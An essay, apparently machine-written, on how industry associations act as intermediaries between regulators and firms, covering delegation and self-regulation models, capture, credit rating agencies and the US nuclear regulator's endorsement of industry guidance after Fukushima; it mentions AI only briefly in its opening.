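# Industry Associations as Channels for Regulation, and Whether They Can Carry AI Safety Requirements

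## What a regulatory intermediary is and what it does

An industry association is a membership body that firms in one line of business set up and pay for. Banks, retailers, advertisers and chemical makers all have them. They are best known for lobbying ministers, legislators and regulators on the industry's behalf. A government that wants several thousand firms to change how they work will also often go through their association, which explains the new duty to its members, writes the manual, passes complaints back and, in some industries, punishes members who break the rules.

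AI companies have such bodies too. *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation*, by BBB National Programs, cites the Frontier Model Forum, which draws on its member companies' expertise to work on the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems. BBB National Programs runs self-regulatory schemes, so it has an interest in self-regulation. It is an open question whether an association of AI developers could carry binding safety requirements as well as advice. Finance, workplace safety and online services have used industry bodies this way for years, and their experience is relevant.

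### The three-party scheme

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator that makes a rule and a firm that has to obey it. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, added a third. In their R–I–T scheme, a regulator acts on a target through an intermediary, which they define as any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The definition is deliberately wide and includes certification companies, credit rating agencies, campaign groups, networks of government agencies and even states.

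The tie between regulator and intermediary can be formal or informal. A regulator may sign a contract with an inspection company. It may encourage and support an existing organisation, which the three scholars call orchestration. Or it may require firms to disclose information, expecting campaigners to read it and put pressure on them. Intermediaries can also form a chain. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration relies on private auditors to check food imports, and on other private bodies to accredit those auditors.

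Industry associations fit the scheme awkwardly because the intermediary is made up of the targets. Abbott and colleagues concede that one could treat an association as identical to its members. But they add that it may develop its own interests, since it acts for the industry rather than any single firm, and may gain some autonomy. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the association acts as the regulator and its members are the targets. R, I and T therefore stand for roles, and one organisation can fill more than one of them.

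The scheme is more a vocabulary than a theory, and it yields few predictions. One, from Abbott and colleagues, is that regulators will rely on intermediaries to interpret rules most often where the rules are broad or ambiguous, or where they cover very different kinds of firm. Their concluding article, *Enriching the RIT framework* (2017), describes the model as a baseline for more complicated analyses.

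### Four jobs

An industry body can do four separate jobs for a regulator.

An intermediary can *translate* a general duty into instructions that a manager can follow. It can also *transmit* those instructions to the people who need them, through circulars, training days, helplines and templates. For example, the Retail Industry Leaders Association in the United States runs a compliance centre that offers its members courses and comparisons with their peers. Abbott and colleagues treat translation and transmission together, as parts of implementation, but an association can do one well and the other badly, for instance by writing an excellent manual that nobody opens.

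An intermediary can *report back* to the regulator. An association's members find out where a rule is unclear, where it doesn't suit their circumstances, and where a cheaper method would achieve the same end, and the association collects this feedback and passes it on. Abbott and colleagues point out that a good intermediary filters what it hears, which makes the feedback more useful and shields the regulator from direct pressure by firms. The intermediary can also add requests of its own.

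Finally, it can *monitor and enforce*. An association needs no power over its members to translate, transmit and report back, but to enforce rules it must be able to see what members do and take something away from them, such as a certificate, a label or membership itself. The Receivables Management Association International, a body for debt collectors and debt buyers, runs a certification programme whose requirements, according to BBB National Programs, go beyond the law.

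### Associations, self-regulatory organisations, standards bodies and auditors

Four kinds of organisation do these jobs, and writers often conflate them. A *trade association* is a membership body that firms in one industry fund to represent them to government. It usually has little power over its members. A *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO) is an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and enforces them, with or without government oversight. The two differ in function, so an association that starts to discipline its members has become an SRO for that purpose, whatever its name.

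A *standards body* writes technical specifications that firms adopt by choice or because a customer, contract or law requires it. The best-known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For most of its standards, ISO also sets procedures for the auditors who check whether firms comply. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019) explain in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* that in most countries auditors need accreditation before they can certify firms.

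*Paid auditors* check whether a firm follows a rule that someone else wrote, and in many private schemes the firm they inspect pays them. Where firms can choose among auditors, they can shop for a lenient one. One of the cases Abbott and colleagues use to show how intermediaries fail is the Karachi factory that burned in 2012, soon after accredited private auditors certified it. Consultants are in a similar position. *Private Facilitators of Public Regulation* (Owen, 2021) studies environmental consultants who work mostly for profit-making companies and also act as go-betweens with government.

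Auditors and industry associations face different commercial pressures. A strict auditor risks losing one client, while an association that is strict risks displeasing the whole industry at once. However, its members cannot easily switch to a rival association that represents the same firms.

### Why regulators use industry bodies, and the dual role

Abbott and colleagues list four capacities that a regulator may want to borrow: operational capacity (staff, contacts and access to the firms), expertise, legitimacy with those being regulated, and independence. A trade association is well placed to supply the first three, because it can reach its members, knows how they work and may have their trust. Lesley Titcomb, an official at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, made the argument about expertise when she told compliance officers that guidance from trade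 bodies was more likely to be "fit for purpose", Professional Adviser reported.

The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets conditions for guidance that trade bodies want it to endorse. Its *Confirmation criteria* tells them not to expect money for the drafting. The FCA also insists that the guidance be free and open to everyone. Some trade bodies had wanted to keep it for their members, understandably, since guidance is part of what members pay for. An association's ordinary channels reach only its members. When HM Treasury listed the anti-money-laundering guidance it had approved under 2007 regulations, it noted that the banking industry's text addressed the needs of firms in the drafting group's member bodies and that others "may also find it helpful".

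A trade association cannot easily be independent of its members. It has a *dual role* when it both represents firms and communicates or enforces the rules that apply to them. Its staff may have previously lobbied against a duty they now explain to members, and the members who pay their salaries would bear the cost of a strict interpretation. The concern is *capture*, in which regulation shifts away from its public purpose and towards the interests of the regulated firms. Economists and political scientists have modelled capture formally.

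In a short version of their scheme in Lodge (2016), *Regulation scholarship in crisis?*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal argue that whether an intermediary makes capture easier or harder depends on how many parties a firm has to win over. If winning over either the regulator or the intermediary is enough, firms will target whichever is easier. If they must win over both, and the two watch each other, capture becomes harder. This argument is less reassuring for a trade association than for an outside body, since firms do not need to win over an organisation they already own. Preventing capture then depends almost entirely on the regulator and its *government backstop*, meaning a public authority's power to reject, overrule or replace what the industry body does.

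### Degrees of legal force

The documents that industry bodies write range from informal advice that hardly binds firms to rules that bind them as tightly as a statute. An association may, for example, publish an advisory handbook that no regulator has reviewed. A firm breaks no law by ignoring the handbook, but the underlying duty still applies, and the firm risks getting the rule wrong if it works it out alone.

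*Endorsed guidance* is guidance that an industry body writes and a regulator formally accepts as one way to comply. Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval* summarised three options the FSA considered. A "safe harbour" would have required changes to the regulator's own rulebook. A "sturdy breakwater" would bind only the regulator. "Implicit recognition" would bind no one. The FSA preferred the breakwater, and its successor, the FCA, still works that way. The FCA will not act against a firm for conduct in line with guidance it had confirmed at the time. It does not presume that a firm that ignored the guidance broke the rule, but once it has established a breach by other means, it may use the guidance to judge how serious the breach was and whether the firm could have foreseen it. Courts and the financial ombudsman remain free to disagree, so a firm can follow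 the guidance and still lose to a customer. Take-up looks modest. Of the nine pieces on the FCA's list of confirmed guidance, eight have expired, and the other covers radio advertisements for car finance and similar promotions by motor brands.

British anti-money-laundering law goes further by giving legal weight to a trade association's guidance if the Treasury approves it. Under the *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds (Information on the Payer)* Regulations (2017), an "appropriate body" can write this guidance, and the term includes any body representative of a trade. Before deciding that a firm broke the rules, the supervisor must consider whether the firm followed the approved guidance. The Bar Council (2024) tells barristers that they need not follow the approved guidance for lawyers, but that their regulator may ask them to justify a departure and a criminal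 court must take compliance into account.

Another step reverses the burden of proof. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2024) distinguishes its ordinary guidance, which is optional, from its Approved Codes of Practice. If prosecutors prove that a firm did not follow the relevant part of a code, the firm must show it complied with the law in some other way, or the court will find it at fault. HSE approves these codes itself, with a minister's consent, so they are not industry texts, but the same rule could apply to a code written by an industry association.

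An *industry code* is a set of duties that industry drafts and a regulator makes binding by registering or approving it. Australia regulates harmful online material this way. In a statement carried by Medianet (2025), the associations behind the codes explained that the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, asks for a code, the associations draft it, and registration makes it enforceable. After that, a firm can no longer choose another route. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists directions to comply, formal warnings, infringement notices, enforceable undertakings and court action. eSafety puts the maximum civil penalty at A$49.5 million per breach.

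Australia's regulator, eSafety, does turn down industry drafts that it finds inadequate. It registered six of the eight codes drafted for the most harmful categories of material, according to its *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024). In April 2025 the Commissioner told the drafters of a second set that none of their codes gave enough protection, and gave them until 20 May to submit better ones. The arrangement is democratically odd because Parliament can strike down a standard that the regulator writes itself but, as eSafety acknowledges, has no equivalent period to scrutinise a code that industry drafted.

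Delegated rule-making is at the strong end of the range. The industry body continually writes rules and punishes breaches itself. The standard example is FINRA, which regulates American brokerages and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A firm that ignores such a body can lose its right to do business.

### One duty, from statute to checklist

An example shows how the jobs and the legal force combine. Suppose that, after a fatal accident, a legislature requires companies that service lifts to keep adequate records so that an investigator can find out what went wrong. The duty then passes through five parties.

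| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Statute | Firms must keep adequate records of their safety checks. |
| Regulator's rule | Records must allow an inspector to reconstruct each check. |
| Association's guidance | One way to comply is to complete the model form and keep it for three years. |
| Association's circular to members | Complete the model form and keep it for three years. |
| Member's checklist | Model form on file: yes or no? |

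The regulator's rule narrows the statute, but openly and under legal authority. The association's guidance makes a bigger change, because it substitutes a form for the test of whether an inspector could reconstruct the check. The drafters may leave out an awkward box, such as one for the engineer's doubts, or ask for more than the law does. The FCA's conditions for confirming guidance address these changes. Drafters must tie their guidance to a particular rule, mark whatever goes beyond the minimum, and show that they have weighed consumers' interests. The FCA's rulebook prevails in any conflict.

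The circular leaves out the words "one way to comply", so it presents an option as a requirement. The FCA doesn't allow this in the industry guidance it confirms, which must be voluntary and must not be presented as exhaustive. But its confirmation covers only the document itself, and a hurried email or a trainer's slide about the document can easily drop the qualification. The checklist also leaves out the purpose of the duty, so a form with "OK" in every box passes.

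Monitoring can then entrench the change. Abbott and colleagues observe that inspection companies prefer desk audits to field audits, because they cost less and give more consistent results, and that these companies press regulators for rules that paperwork can satisfy. An auditor of lift companies would therefore count forms. Reporting back can also weaken the requirement. If members complain about storage, the association may ask the regulator to require one year of it instead of three, and a regulator that knows the trade mainly through the association has little other information with which to judge the request. Endorsement makes the problem more serious, since a company with a complete set of forms would have a defence against the regulator even if no investigator could learn anything from them.

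Real duties do shift in this way, though there is better evidence of how this happens than of how often. For *Rule-Intermediaries in Action* (2015), Talesh attended consumer law conferences and interviewed officials, business people and others with a stake in the rules, and found that consumer rights meant different things to different participants. Brès and colleagues describe intermediaries that gradually transform a rule or empty it of content, sometimes without the authority's knowledge.

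Still, a lift engineer cannot apply the word "adequate" until somebody defines it, and a small company with a model form may well keep better records than it would with only the statute. To find out whether the form has improved records, the regulator would have to sample completed forms and try to reconstruct the checks from them. The association's own count of forms on file cannot replace that test.

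## Economic and political theory of delegating to an industry body

A regulator that lets an association decide what counts as an "adequate" record gains the association's knowledge, but gets a rule closer to what the association's members want. Economists have a model for weighing the knowledge against the bias. It is too simple to settle any real case, but it shows roughly when an expert with an interest in the outcome should write the rule.

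### Expertise against bias

Suppose a regulator must set the highest permitted level of some hazard, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right limit depends on technical facts that the industry body knows and the regulator doesn't. The regulator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely to be the right limit. The industry body always wants a limit higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b. The regulator's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

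If the regulator decides alone, its best guess is 0.5 and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the industry body write the rule, the limit is always too high by b and the loss is b². Delegation is therefore better as long as b is below about 0.289, which is a large bias, more than a quarter of the whole scale.

The regulator could also ask the body for advice and make the decision itself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the advice is more informative when the two sides want similar things. With the bias b at 0.1, the advice can distinguish at most two ranges, because the body would sometimes gain by exaggerating if the regulator trusted more detailed reports. The body reports whether the right limit is below or above 0.3, and the regulator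 sets the limit at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. The ranges divide at 0.3 because a body that knows the right limit is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The average loss is about 0.031, about three times the 0.01 from delegation.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two arrangements and finds that delegation beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the regulator's uncertainty. A body that makes the decision itself has no reason to exaggerate. In the example, advice carries no information once b reaches 0.25, yet delegation still beats deciding alone until b reaches 0.289. Between those values, the regulator should disregard the body's advice on the right limit but still let the body set it. At b = 0.3, the loss from delegation is 0.09, and the regulator does better by deciding alone.

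*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives a general analysis of a middle course, in which the regulator commits in advance to a set of permitted decisions and the expert chooses among them. In the example, the regulator's best choice is a ceiling at 1 − b. When b is 0.3, the body can choose any limit up to 0.7, and the loss falls to 0.054.

| Regulator's choice | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.27 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
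|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask for advice, then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegate fully | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Delegate with a ceiling at 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.054 |

Setting that ceiling requires knowing b, and an association has no reason to disclose it. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a regulator unsure of the expert's preferences should still set a single cap, provided it dislikes large errors strongly enough. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal, here the regulator, worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because a body that expects its drafts to be judged case by case writes whatever will pass, so the regulator again loses the benefit of the body's knowledge. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has more than a veto, because it can write its own standard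 when it rejects an industry draft.

The result depends heavily on how little the regulator knows. If its own staff could narrow the range of possible limits by half, the loss from deciding alone would fall to about 0.021, and the largest bias worth accepting would fall from 0.289 to 0.144. If the regulator loses its experts, both figures rise, and delegation looks better only because the regulator has become worse at deciding alone.

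The model treats a limit that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which is wrong for a hazard that kills people. It gives the industry body one fixed preference, although its members disagree. It also assumes that the regulator and the industry body interact only once, that the regulator cannot pay for research, and that nobody else has any influence. The model ends once the rule is written, which implicitly assumes that every firm complies.

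### Why a self-regulatory organisation enforces too little

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) model enforcement by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) in finance, whose members handle customers' money and may cheat. The SRO decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose, aiming to make its members as well off as possible, and it investigates less often than customers would choose. Members still compete with one another for business, but the SRO's control over enforcement gives them market power as a group.

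Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, describe a client who can't see how an investment turned out, which lets the agent report a poor result and keep the difference. The threat of punishment can keep the agent honest cheaply, but only if somebody investigates. Otherwise the client has to offer a success fee generous enough that reporting a good result pays better than lying. By investigating rarely, the SRO makes punishment ineffective and pushes clients towards the fee. The only limit on this is that clients with good alternatives take their money elsewhere.

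In an extension of this model, the government can also investigate, but at higher cost because it knows less than the SRO. It sees how often the SRO investigates and then decides whether to do more. In Van Koten and Ortmann's baseline case, an investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40, and each can investigate reports of a poor result at one of three rates.

| How often the SRO investigates | SRO's payoff if there is no government | Government's best reply | SRO's payoff after that reply |
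|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 67% | 8 |
| 32% of reports | 17 | 32% | 10 |
| 67% of reports | 11 | Never | 11 |

Without the threat of government investigations, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32% of reports. When the government can also investigate, the SRO does best by investigating 67%, because the government then opens no cases and clients don't have to pay for expensive government investigations. Clients' combined payoff rises from 7 to 13. DeMarzo and colleagues describe the SRO as doing just enough to pre-empt the government.

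So the SRO's behavior depends on what the government would do in its place. When Van Koten and Ortmann raise the government's cost from 40 to 55, the rate that keeps the government out drops from 67% to 54%. Cutting a regulator's budget could therefore weaken an industry body's enforcement even if the regulator had never used the money to investigate anyone. The SRO does not always pre-empt the government, however. In two of their eight sets of numbers, it earns more by staying at the lower rate and letting the government make up the difference.

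Van Koten and Ortmann then tested the model in a laboratory, and its predictions held. People played only the SRO and the government, while the researchers calculated the clients' and agents' moves. The experiment shows that players can find the pre-emptive strategy when they can see the payoffs, but not whether an association's board would read a government's intentions as accurately.

*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models a market in which customers can punish an agent through its reputation, without proof of fraud. Investigations by a self-regulatory organization are more precise than these reputational penalties, but they can crowd them out and leave customers worse off while the organization's members gain.

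Both papers are about cheated customers, but most safety rules protect people who are not customers. The only market limit on an SRO's laxity is that customers can leave, as a saver can leave a lax broker. People who live beside a chemical plant have no business to take elsewhere, so government has to supply more of the pressure.

### Capture, and two answers to it

All this assumes that the government wants the rule enforced, and a captured government does not. Economic models of capture, the best known of which is George Stigler's from 1971, explain it by unequal stakes. A weak rule may be worth millions to each firm and cost each member of the public very little, so firms lobby hard and the public mostly doesn't notice.

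Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that the word "capture" covers both harmful and beneficial outcomes. They treat regulation as a repeated game in which a firm complies or evades and an agency cooperates or punishes. The public loses if lobbying leads the agency to keep cooperating with a firm that evades. But if lobbying persuades the agency to stop punishing firms that comply, the firms and the agency can both gain. An industry association that complains about pedantic inspectors may therefore benefit the public.

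Trust and capture grow in the same conditions. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that these findings are as consistent with growing cooperation as with capture. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also make cooperation harder. A trade association that acts as the regular go-between for one industry reproduces several of the conditions found in the study.

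Ayres and Braithwaite first propose that an agency escalate its response. It starts with persuasion and, if the firm resists, moves to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. They draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. An agency whose only sanction is to close a company down is in a weak position, because it can't plausibly do that over a minor breach and the company knows it.

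A parallel pyramid applies to the whole industry. Government begins by allowing self-regulation. If that fails, it requires each firm to write its own rules, which the state ratifies and can enforce. The next steps are ordinary regulation with discretionary penalties and then regulation with automatic ones. The prospect of stricter regulation gives an association a reason to discipline its members, and Ayres and Braithwaite expect associations to do so when a few firms put the industry's freedom at risk.

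The Australian study found a group of agencies that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil production, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". The label is generous, because a regulator that never punishes may have frightened firms into compliance or may have been won over by them, and its enforcement record would look the same either way. The SRO model has the same problem, since a government that has deterred laxity also opens no cases.

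Telling these apart requires someone outside the relationship, which is the idea behind their second answer, *tripartism*. The state gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute. A firm that wants to evade a rule must then win over the group as well as the agency. Suppose evasion is worth 5 to the firm and winning over each party takes 2. If the firm only has to win over the agency, it spends 2 and gains 3. Adding two groups raises the total to 6, so the firm gives up.

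These groups need not be charities. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest trade unions for workplace safety and the association of car rental firms for car quality. Wansley, in *Virtuous Capture*, similarly argues that lawmakers can create or strengthen interest groups that stand to profit from good regulation. An industry association may therefore be a useful check on another industry.

Interest groups can also do harm. One that depends on donations may prefer a public fight to a settlement, and sue firms that are cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research by John Scholz on 34 American states, which found that safety enforcement tended to be less effective where labour was more involved. They point out that he measured involvement by counting complaints, which workers may file because enforcement is already poor. They expect groups with real power to behave more moderately, but they call their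 case for tripartism purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, questions whether tripartism would work, arguing that they underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence.

### Free riders and the value of a badge

An industry body's members have separate interests, although the discussion so far has treated the body as a single player. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, and extra safety work by one of them would cost it $10 million. The work would improve the whole industry's standing, which is worth $1 million to each firm and $100 million in total. But the firm doing the work would gain only $1 million from it, so it would rather *free-ride* by leaving the work to others. The threat of tougher regulation doesn't remove this incentive, because each firm would also like the others to do the work that keeps the government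 away. The association therefore has to be able to punish firms that don't do their share.

Expulsion is a weak punishment when membership is voluntary. An expelled firm stops paying its subscription but stays in business, and it can still cause an accident that damages everyone. The association also can no longer see as much of how the firm works. Expulsion has more force where firms need membership to trade, as American brokerages need to belong to FINRA.

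A membership badge can also attract unsafe firms. Customers look for a badge when they can't judge a firm's safety themselves, so a firm with a well-known good record needs one less than a firm with something to hide. If nobody checks, the second firm can get the badge just by paying the subscription. Suppose the badge is worth 5 to a poor performer, which would lose 20 if it were caught and expelled. It will join without improving unless the chance of getting caught is above one in four. As more such firms join, the badge becomes less informative, and good firms have less reason to keep paying for it.

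An association can therefore gain members and have a strict code while its members' average conduct gets worse. Inspections and penalties large enough to deter violations would prevent this, but both cost money, and the members would have to vote for them.

### When the regulator cannot do without the intermediary

A regulator that discovers any of these failures is supposed to step in, but *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017) explains why it may be unable to. The paper studies credit rating agencies, private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. They are not industry associations, but since the 1970s the borrowers they rate have paid them, and these fees make up roughly 80 to 95 percent of their income.

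American regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules because they wanted requirements to vary with risk but lacked the staff to measure risk themselves. A bank holding poorly rated assets might have to keep more capital in reserve. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and rules referred to ratings. Three companies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had about 95 percent of the world market. Official use added to the agencies' standing because investors took it as a sign that the ratings were reliable.

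The agencies then badly underestimated the risk of the mortgage-backed products at the centre of the global financial crisis. In 2010 Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required every federal agency to find its references to ratings and replace them within a year. Kruck reports that by the end of 2016 regulators had effectively carried out only a minority of the law's requirements on rating agencies.

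They had considered the alternatives and disliked all of them. Earlier uniform rules that ignored risk had encouraged banks to take more of it. Letting banks rate their own assets would leave the job to the firms being regulated, and small banks lacked the skill to do it. A public rating agency would be expensive, and the Federal Reserve said that supervisors generally did not have the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions. More competition among private agencies might not help either, because borrowers could choose the most lenient one.

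In any case, withdrawing official recognition would have achieved less than it seems. In Kruck's hypothetical example, a regulator gives an intermediary ten units of power, which the intermediary uses to build a hundred more over 25 years. Taking back the original ten then makes little difference. Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. Regulators settled for supervising the rating agencies more closely, which may have strengthened the agencies by confirming their status as official gatekeepers.

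Kruck identifies three conditions that make an intermediary hard to remove: it had power of its own at the start, the regulator gave it a large role, and the arrangement lasted a long time. Over the years, the regulator neglects the skills it has outsourced. In the delegation model, its uncertainty grows, so it rationally accepts more bias from the intermediary than it would have at first. The regulator chose a strong intermediary because it needed that strength, but the same strength makes the intermediary hard to control, a problem Kruck calls the selection dilemma.

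Kruck chose this single case because the attempt to withdraw failed, so it can't show how common such failures are. A trade association also lacks the rating agencies' independent influence over the capital markets. But an association is often the only body that can reach a whole industry, and a regulator without technical staff would have the same trouble replacing it.

### Predictions that data can test

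If the delegation model is roughly right, rules drafted by an industry body should err consistently in one direction, while those drafted by a regulator working alone should err in both. The industry body's bias should be greatest where compliance is expensive for members, and a ceiling fixed in advance should reduce it. Testing this requires an independent measure of the right rule, such as later accident records, which are often poor.

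The SRO model predicts that an industry body will investigate more when a government threat becomes credible and less when the threat fades, even if the government brings no cases in either period. Researchers therefore can't test it by counting prosecutions. They need a change in the threat caused by something unrelated to members' behavior, such as an election or a budget cut.

If an association neither inspects nor expels its members, they should do no better than similar firms outside it, and firms with poor records should be keen to join. To separate these two effects, researchers need members' records from before and after they joined. Firms that were already worse when they joined did so for the badge, while those that got worse afterwards were free-riding. Outside inspection with real penalties should reduce both effects. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has given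 researchers a chance to test these predictions.

Tripartism should lead to more penalties against firms that evade the rules. If critics are right about zealous groups, it will also lead to more cases against firms that comply. A study that counts only total penalties could not distinguish between these effects.

Kruck's account implies that after a failure, regulators will be slowest to replace the bodies they have relied on longest, especially when the regulators have few experts of their own. Several examples of a regulator quickly removing a long-established and powerful intermediary would count against this account. Kruck calls for comparisons of successful and failed attempts at such removal.

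## Case histories: trade associations that write guidance for the regulator

An association and a regulator may exchange drafts of a rule for months, although the delegation model treats writing it as a single decision. Outsiders rarely learn who asked for what, but American nuclear power is an exception. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, publishes the industry's drafts, its own objections and some transcripts of the discussion.

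### How the nuclear industry writes guidance

The drafts come from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. In *Transmittal of NEI 12-06, Rev. 0*, NEI project manager Scott Bauer (2012) described it as responsible for unified industry policy. Its members include every utility licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. NEI lobbies for these companies but does not inspect their plants. The industry gives that job to a separate organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

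A guide usually starts with a legal duty that the NRC has imposed or is about to impose. NEI drafts a method for meeting it, and NRC staff discuss the draft with NEI at public meetings. The staff then publish a proposed endorsement listing their exceptions, meaning the passages they won't accept as written, and invite comments. NEI revises its text to address the exceptions. The final endorsement, often a regulatory guide, identifies the revision of NEI's text that it covers and lists any remaining exceptions. Each company then writes a plan for its own plant.

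The Nuclear Energy Institute's members pay for drafting its guidance. They also pay for much of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of that guidance, because Congress requires the commission to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

An endorsed guide is optional. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012) calls the industry text one acceptable approach and says the NRC will judge other methods case by case. This helps the NRC legally, because it normally has to carry out a detailed cost-benefit analysis before it imposes a new requirement on existing plants, and its staff do not count optional guidance as a new requirement. Companies still have good reason to use the guide, since the staff assess plans against it and a company with its own method has to persuade them from scratch that the method is acceptable.

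### A guide for accidents like Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its operators could not keep the reactors cool. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force recommended improvements at American plants, including protecting the emergency equipment they already kept for large fires and explosions. In December 2011, before the NRC issued any order, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) proposed its own programme, FLEX, which relies on portable pumps and generators.

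The industry therefore had a chance to influence the duty as well as the guide. The NRC acknowledges that stakeholders persuaded its staff to take a more performance-based approach than the task force had envisaged. Under such an approach, the regulator states the result and leaves more of the method to the company. A steering committee also widened the aim from protecting existing equipment to keeping the reactor core cool, the used-fuel pools cool, and the containment intact, so the changes did not simply weaken the duty.

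The NRC issued its order on 12 March 2012. It required plants to be able to cope using installed equipment at first, then portable equipment kept on site, and finally supplies from elsewhere for as long as necessary. No company asked for a hearing to contest it. NEI submitted its guide, NEI 12-06, on 4 May and a revised version nine days later. The NRC staff published a draft endorsement on 31 May.

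In the transcript of the meeting that followed, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Subcommittee on Fukushima* (2012), Steven Bloom, the NRC's project manager, recalled 13 or 15 exceptions in the draft endorsement. NEI had agreed to some outright and said it would propose its own wording for others. The staff had no time for the usual exchanges, so they gave NEI one more attempt and planned to keep an exception wherever the two sides still disagreed. NEI's revisions of 3 July and 3 August incorporated many of the exceptions, and the NRC endorsed the guide on 29 August, less than four months after the first submission.

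Everyone else had less opportunity to influence the guidance. The public had 30 days to comment on the draft endorsement, and NEI delivered its July revision four days before the comment period ended. Eric Bowman, the technical lead, warned the committee that outside comments might arrive too late to inform the exchange with NEI, although the staff would consider them in their own document. Seven comments came in. When the committee's chairman invited the public to speak about the guide, nobody did, and the only outsider on the transcript's attendance list worked for NEI.

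The NRC held 12 public meetings on the subject between December 2011 and July 2012 and excluded no one. But keeping up with five versions of a technical document in under four months takes paid staff, and even a member of the advisory committee said that the revisions were coming out faster than he could read them. A public-interest group with the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite propose would have needed engineers as well as a place in the negotiations.

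### What the regulator changed

NEI updated the guide in 2015 to include lessons from its first years of use, and the NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2016) endorsed the new version, Revision 2, with further changes. The table lists the main changes from both rounds. The 2012 changes come from the draft stage, and NEI had incorporated many of the exceptions from that stage by August.

| Subject | NEI's text | NRC staff's response |
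|---|---|---|
| Maintaining portable equipment (2012) | A new maintenance and testing programme | Use methods the NRC had already accepted |
| Flood levels (2012) | No duty to look at neighbouring sites | Consider the flood levels used at adjacent licensed sites |
| Off-site depots (2012) | NRC may inspect and audit them | Each plant's owner must oversee them too, so the NRC can hold it responsible |
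| Cooling used fuel (2016) | No spray among the listed criteria | Add a spray of at least 200 gallons a minute per reactor, with exemptions for some pools |
| Emergency tasks (2016) | A method for checking that staff can do them | Accepted as proof that a task is feasible, but not that people will perform it reliably |
| Changing a plan later (2016) | Wording that matched a rule still under consideration | No position |
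| Very severe earthquakes (2016) | A section still in development | No endorsement until the NRC had reviewed it |

None of these responses loosened the guide, and most added a duty or limited what a company could claim by following it. This fits the prediction that an industry author will err towards leniency, but it is a weak test. Reviewers looking for shortfalls will mostly find shortfalls, and the list cannot include anything NEI left out because it expected a refusal. NEI told the staff it would look for wording they would accept, which is how an expert behaves in Dessein's model when someone else holds a veto.

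Besides rejecting a text, the NRC can accept most of it and add the missing part itself, as it did with the spray. NEI then copied the spray requirement into its next revision, according to the NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2017). If the NRC could only have accepted or rejected the whole guide, it would have had to delay the guide or do without the spray.

### Objections from the advisory committee

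The advisory committee's members, who are independent of the NRC's staff, raised deeper problems than the staff had. John Stetkar, a former plant operator, objected that NEI let companies assume that "robust" equipment would survive. NEI counted equipment as robust if it met the plant's existing design basis, meaning the earthquakes, floods and other hazards that the plant's designers had to allow for. The guide was meant for events beyond those limits.

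Stetkar was particularly worried about electricity. In its starting case, NEI assumed that a plant would lose its alternating current but keep its batteries and the cabinets that distribute power. Stetkar said that studies of severe earthquakes usually found these cabinets among the first things to fail. Bowman replied that this was only the starting case, and other parts of the guide covered connecting generators directly to equipment and starting pumps without power. Stetkar and his colleague Dennis Bley thought that the order of planning still mattered, because operators who expect working batteries will think they have more time.

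NEI was only partly to blame for this assumption. Bloom told the committee that the steering committee had settled it at the start because "we can't take everything away". An assumption that looks like industry bias in the finished guide may have come from the regulator.

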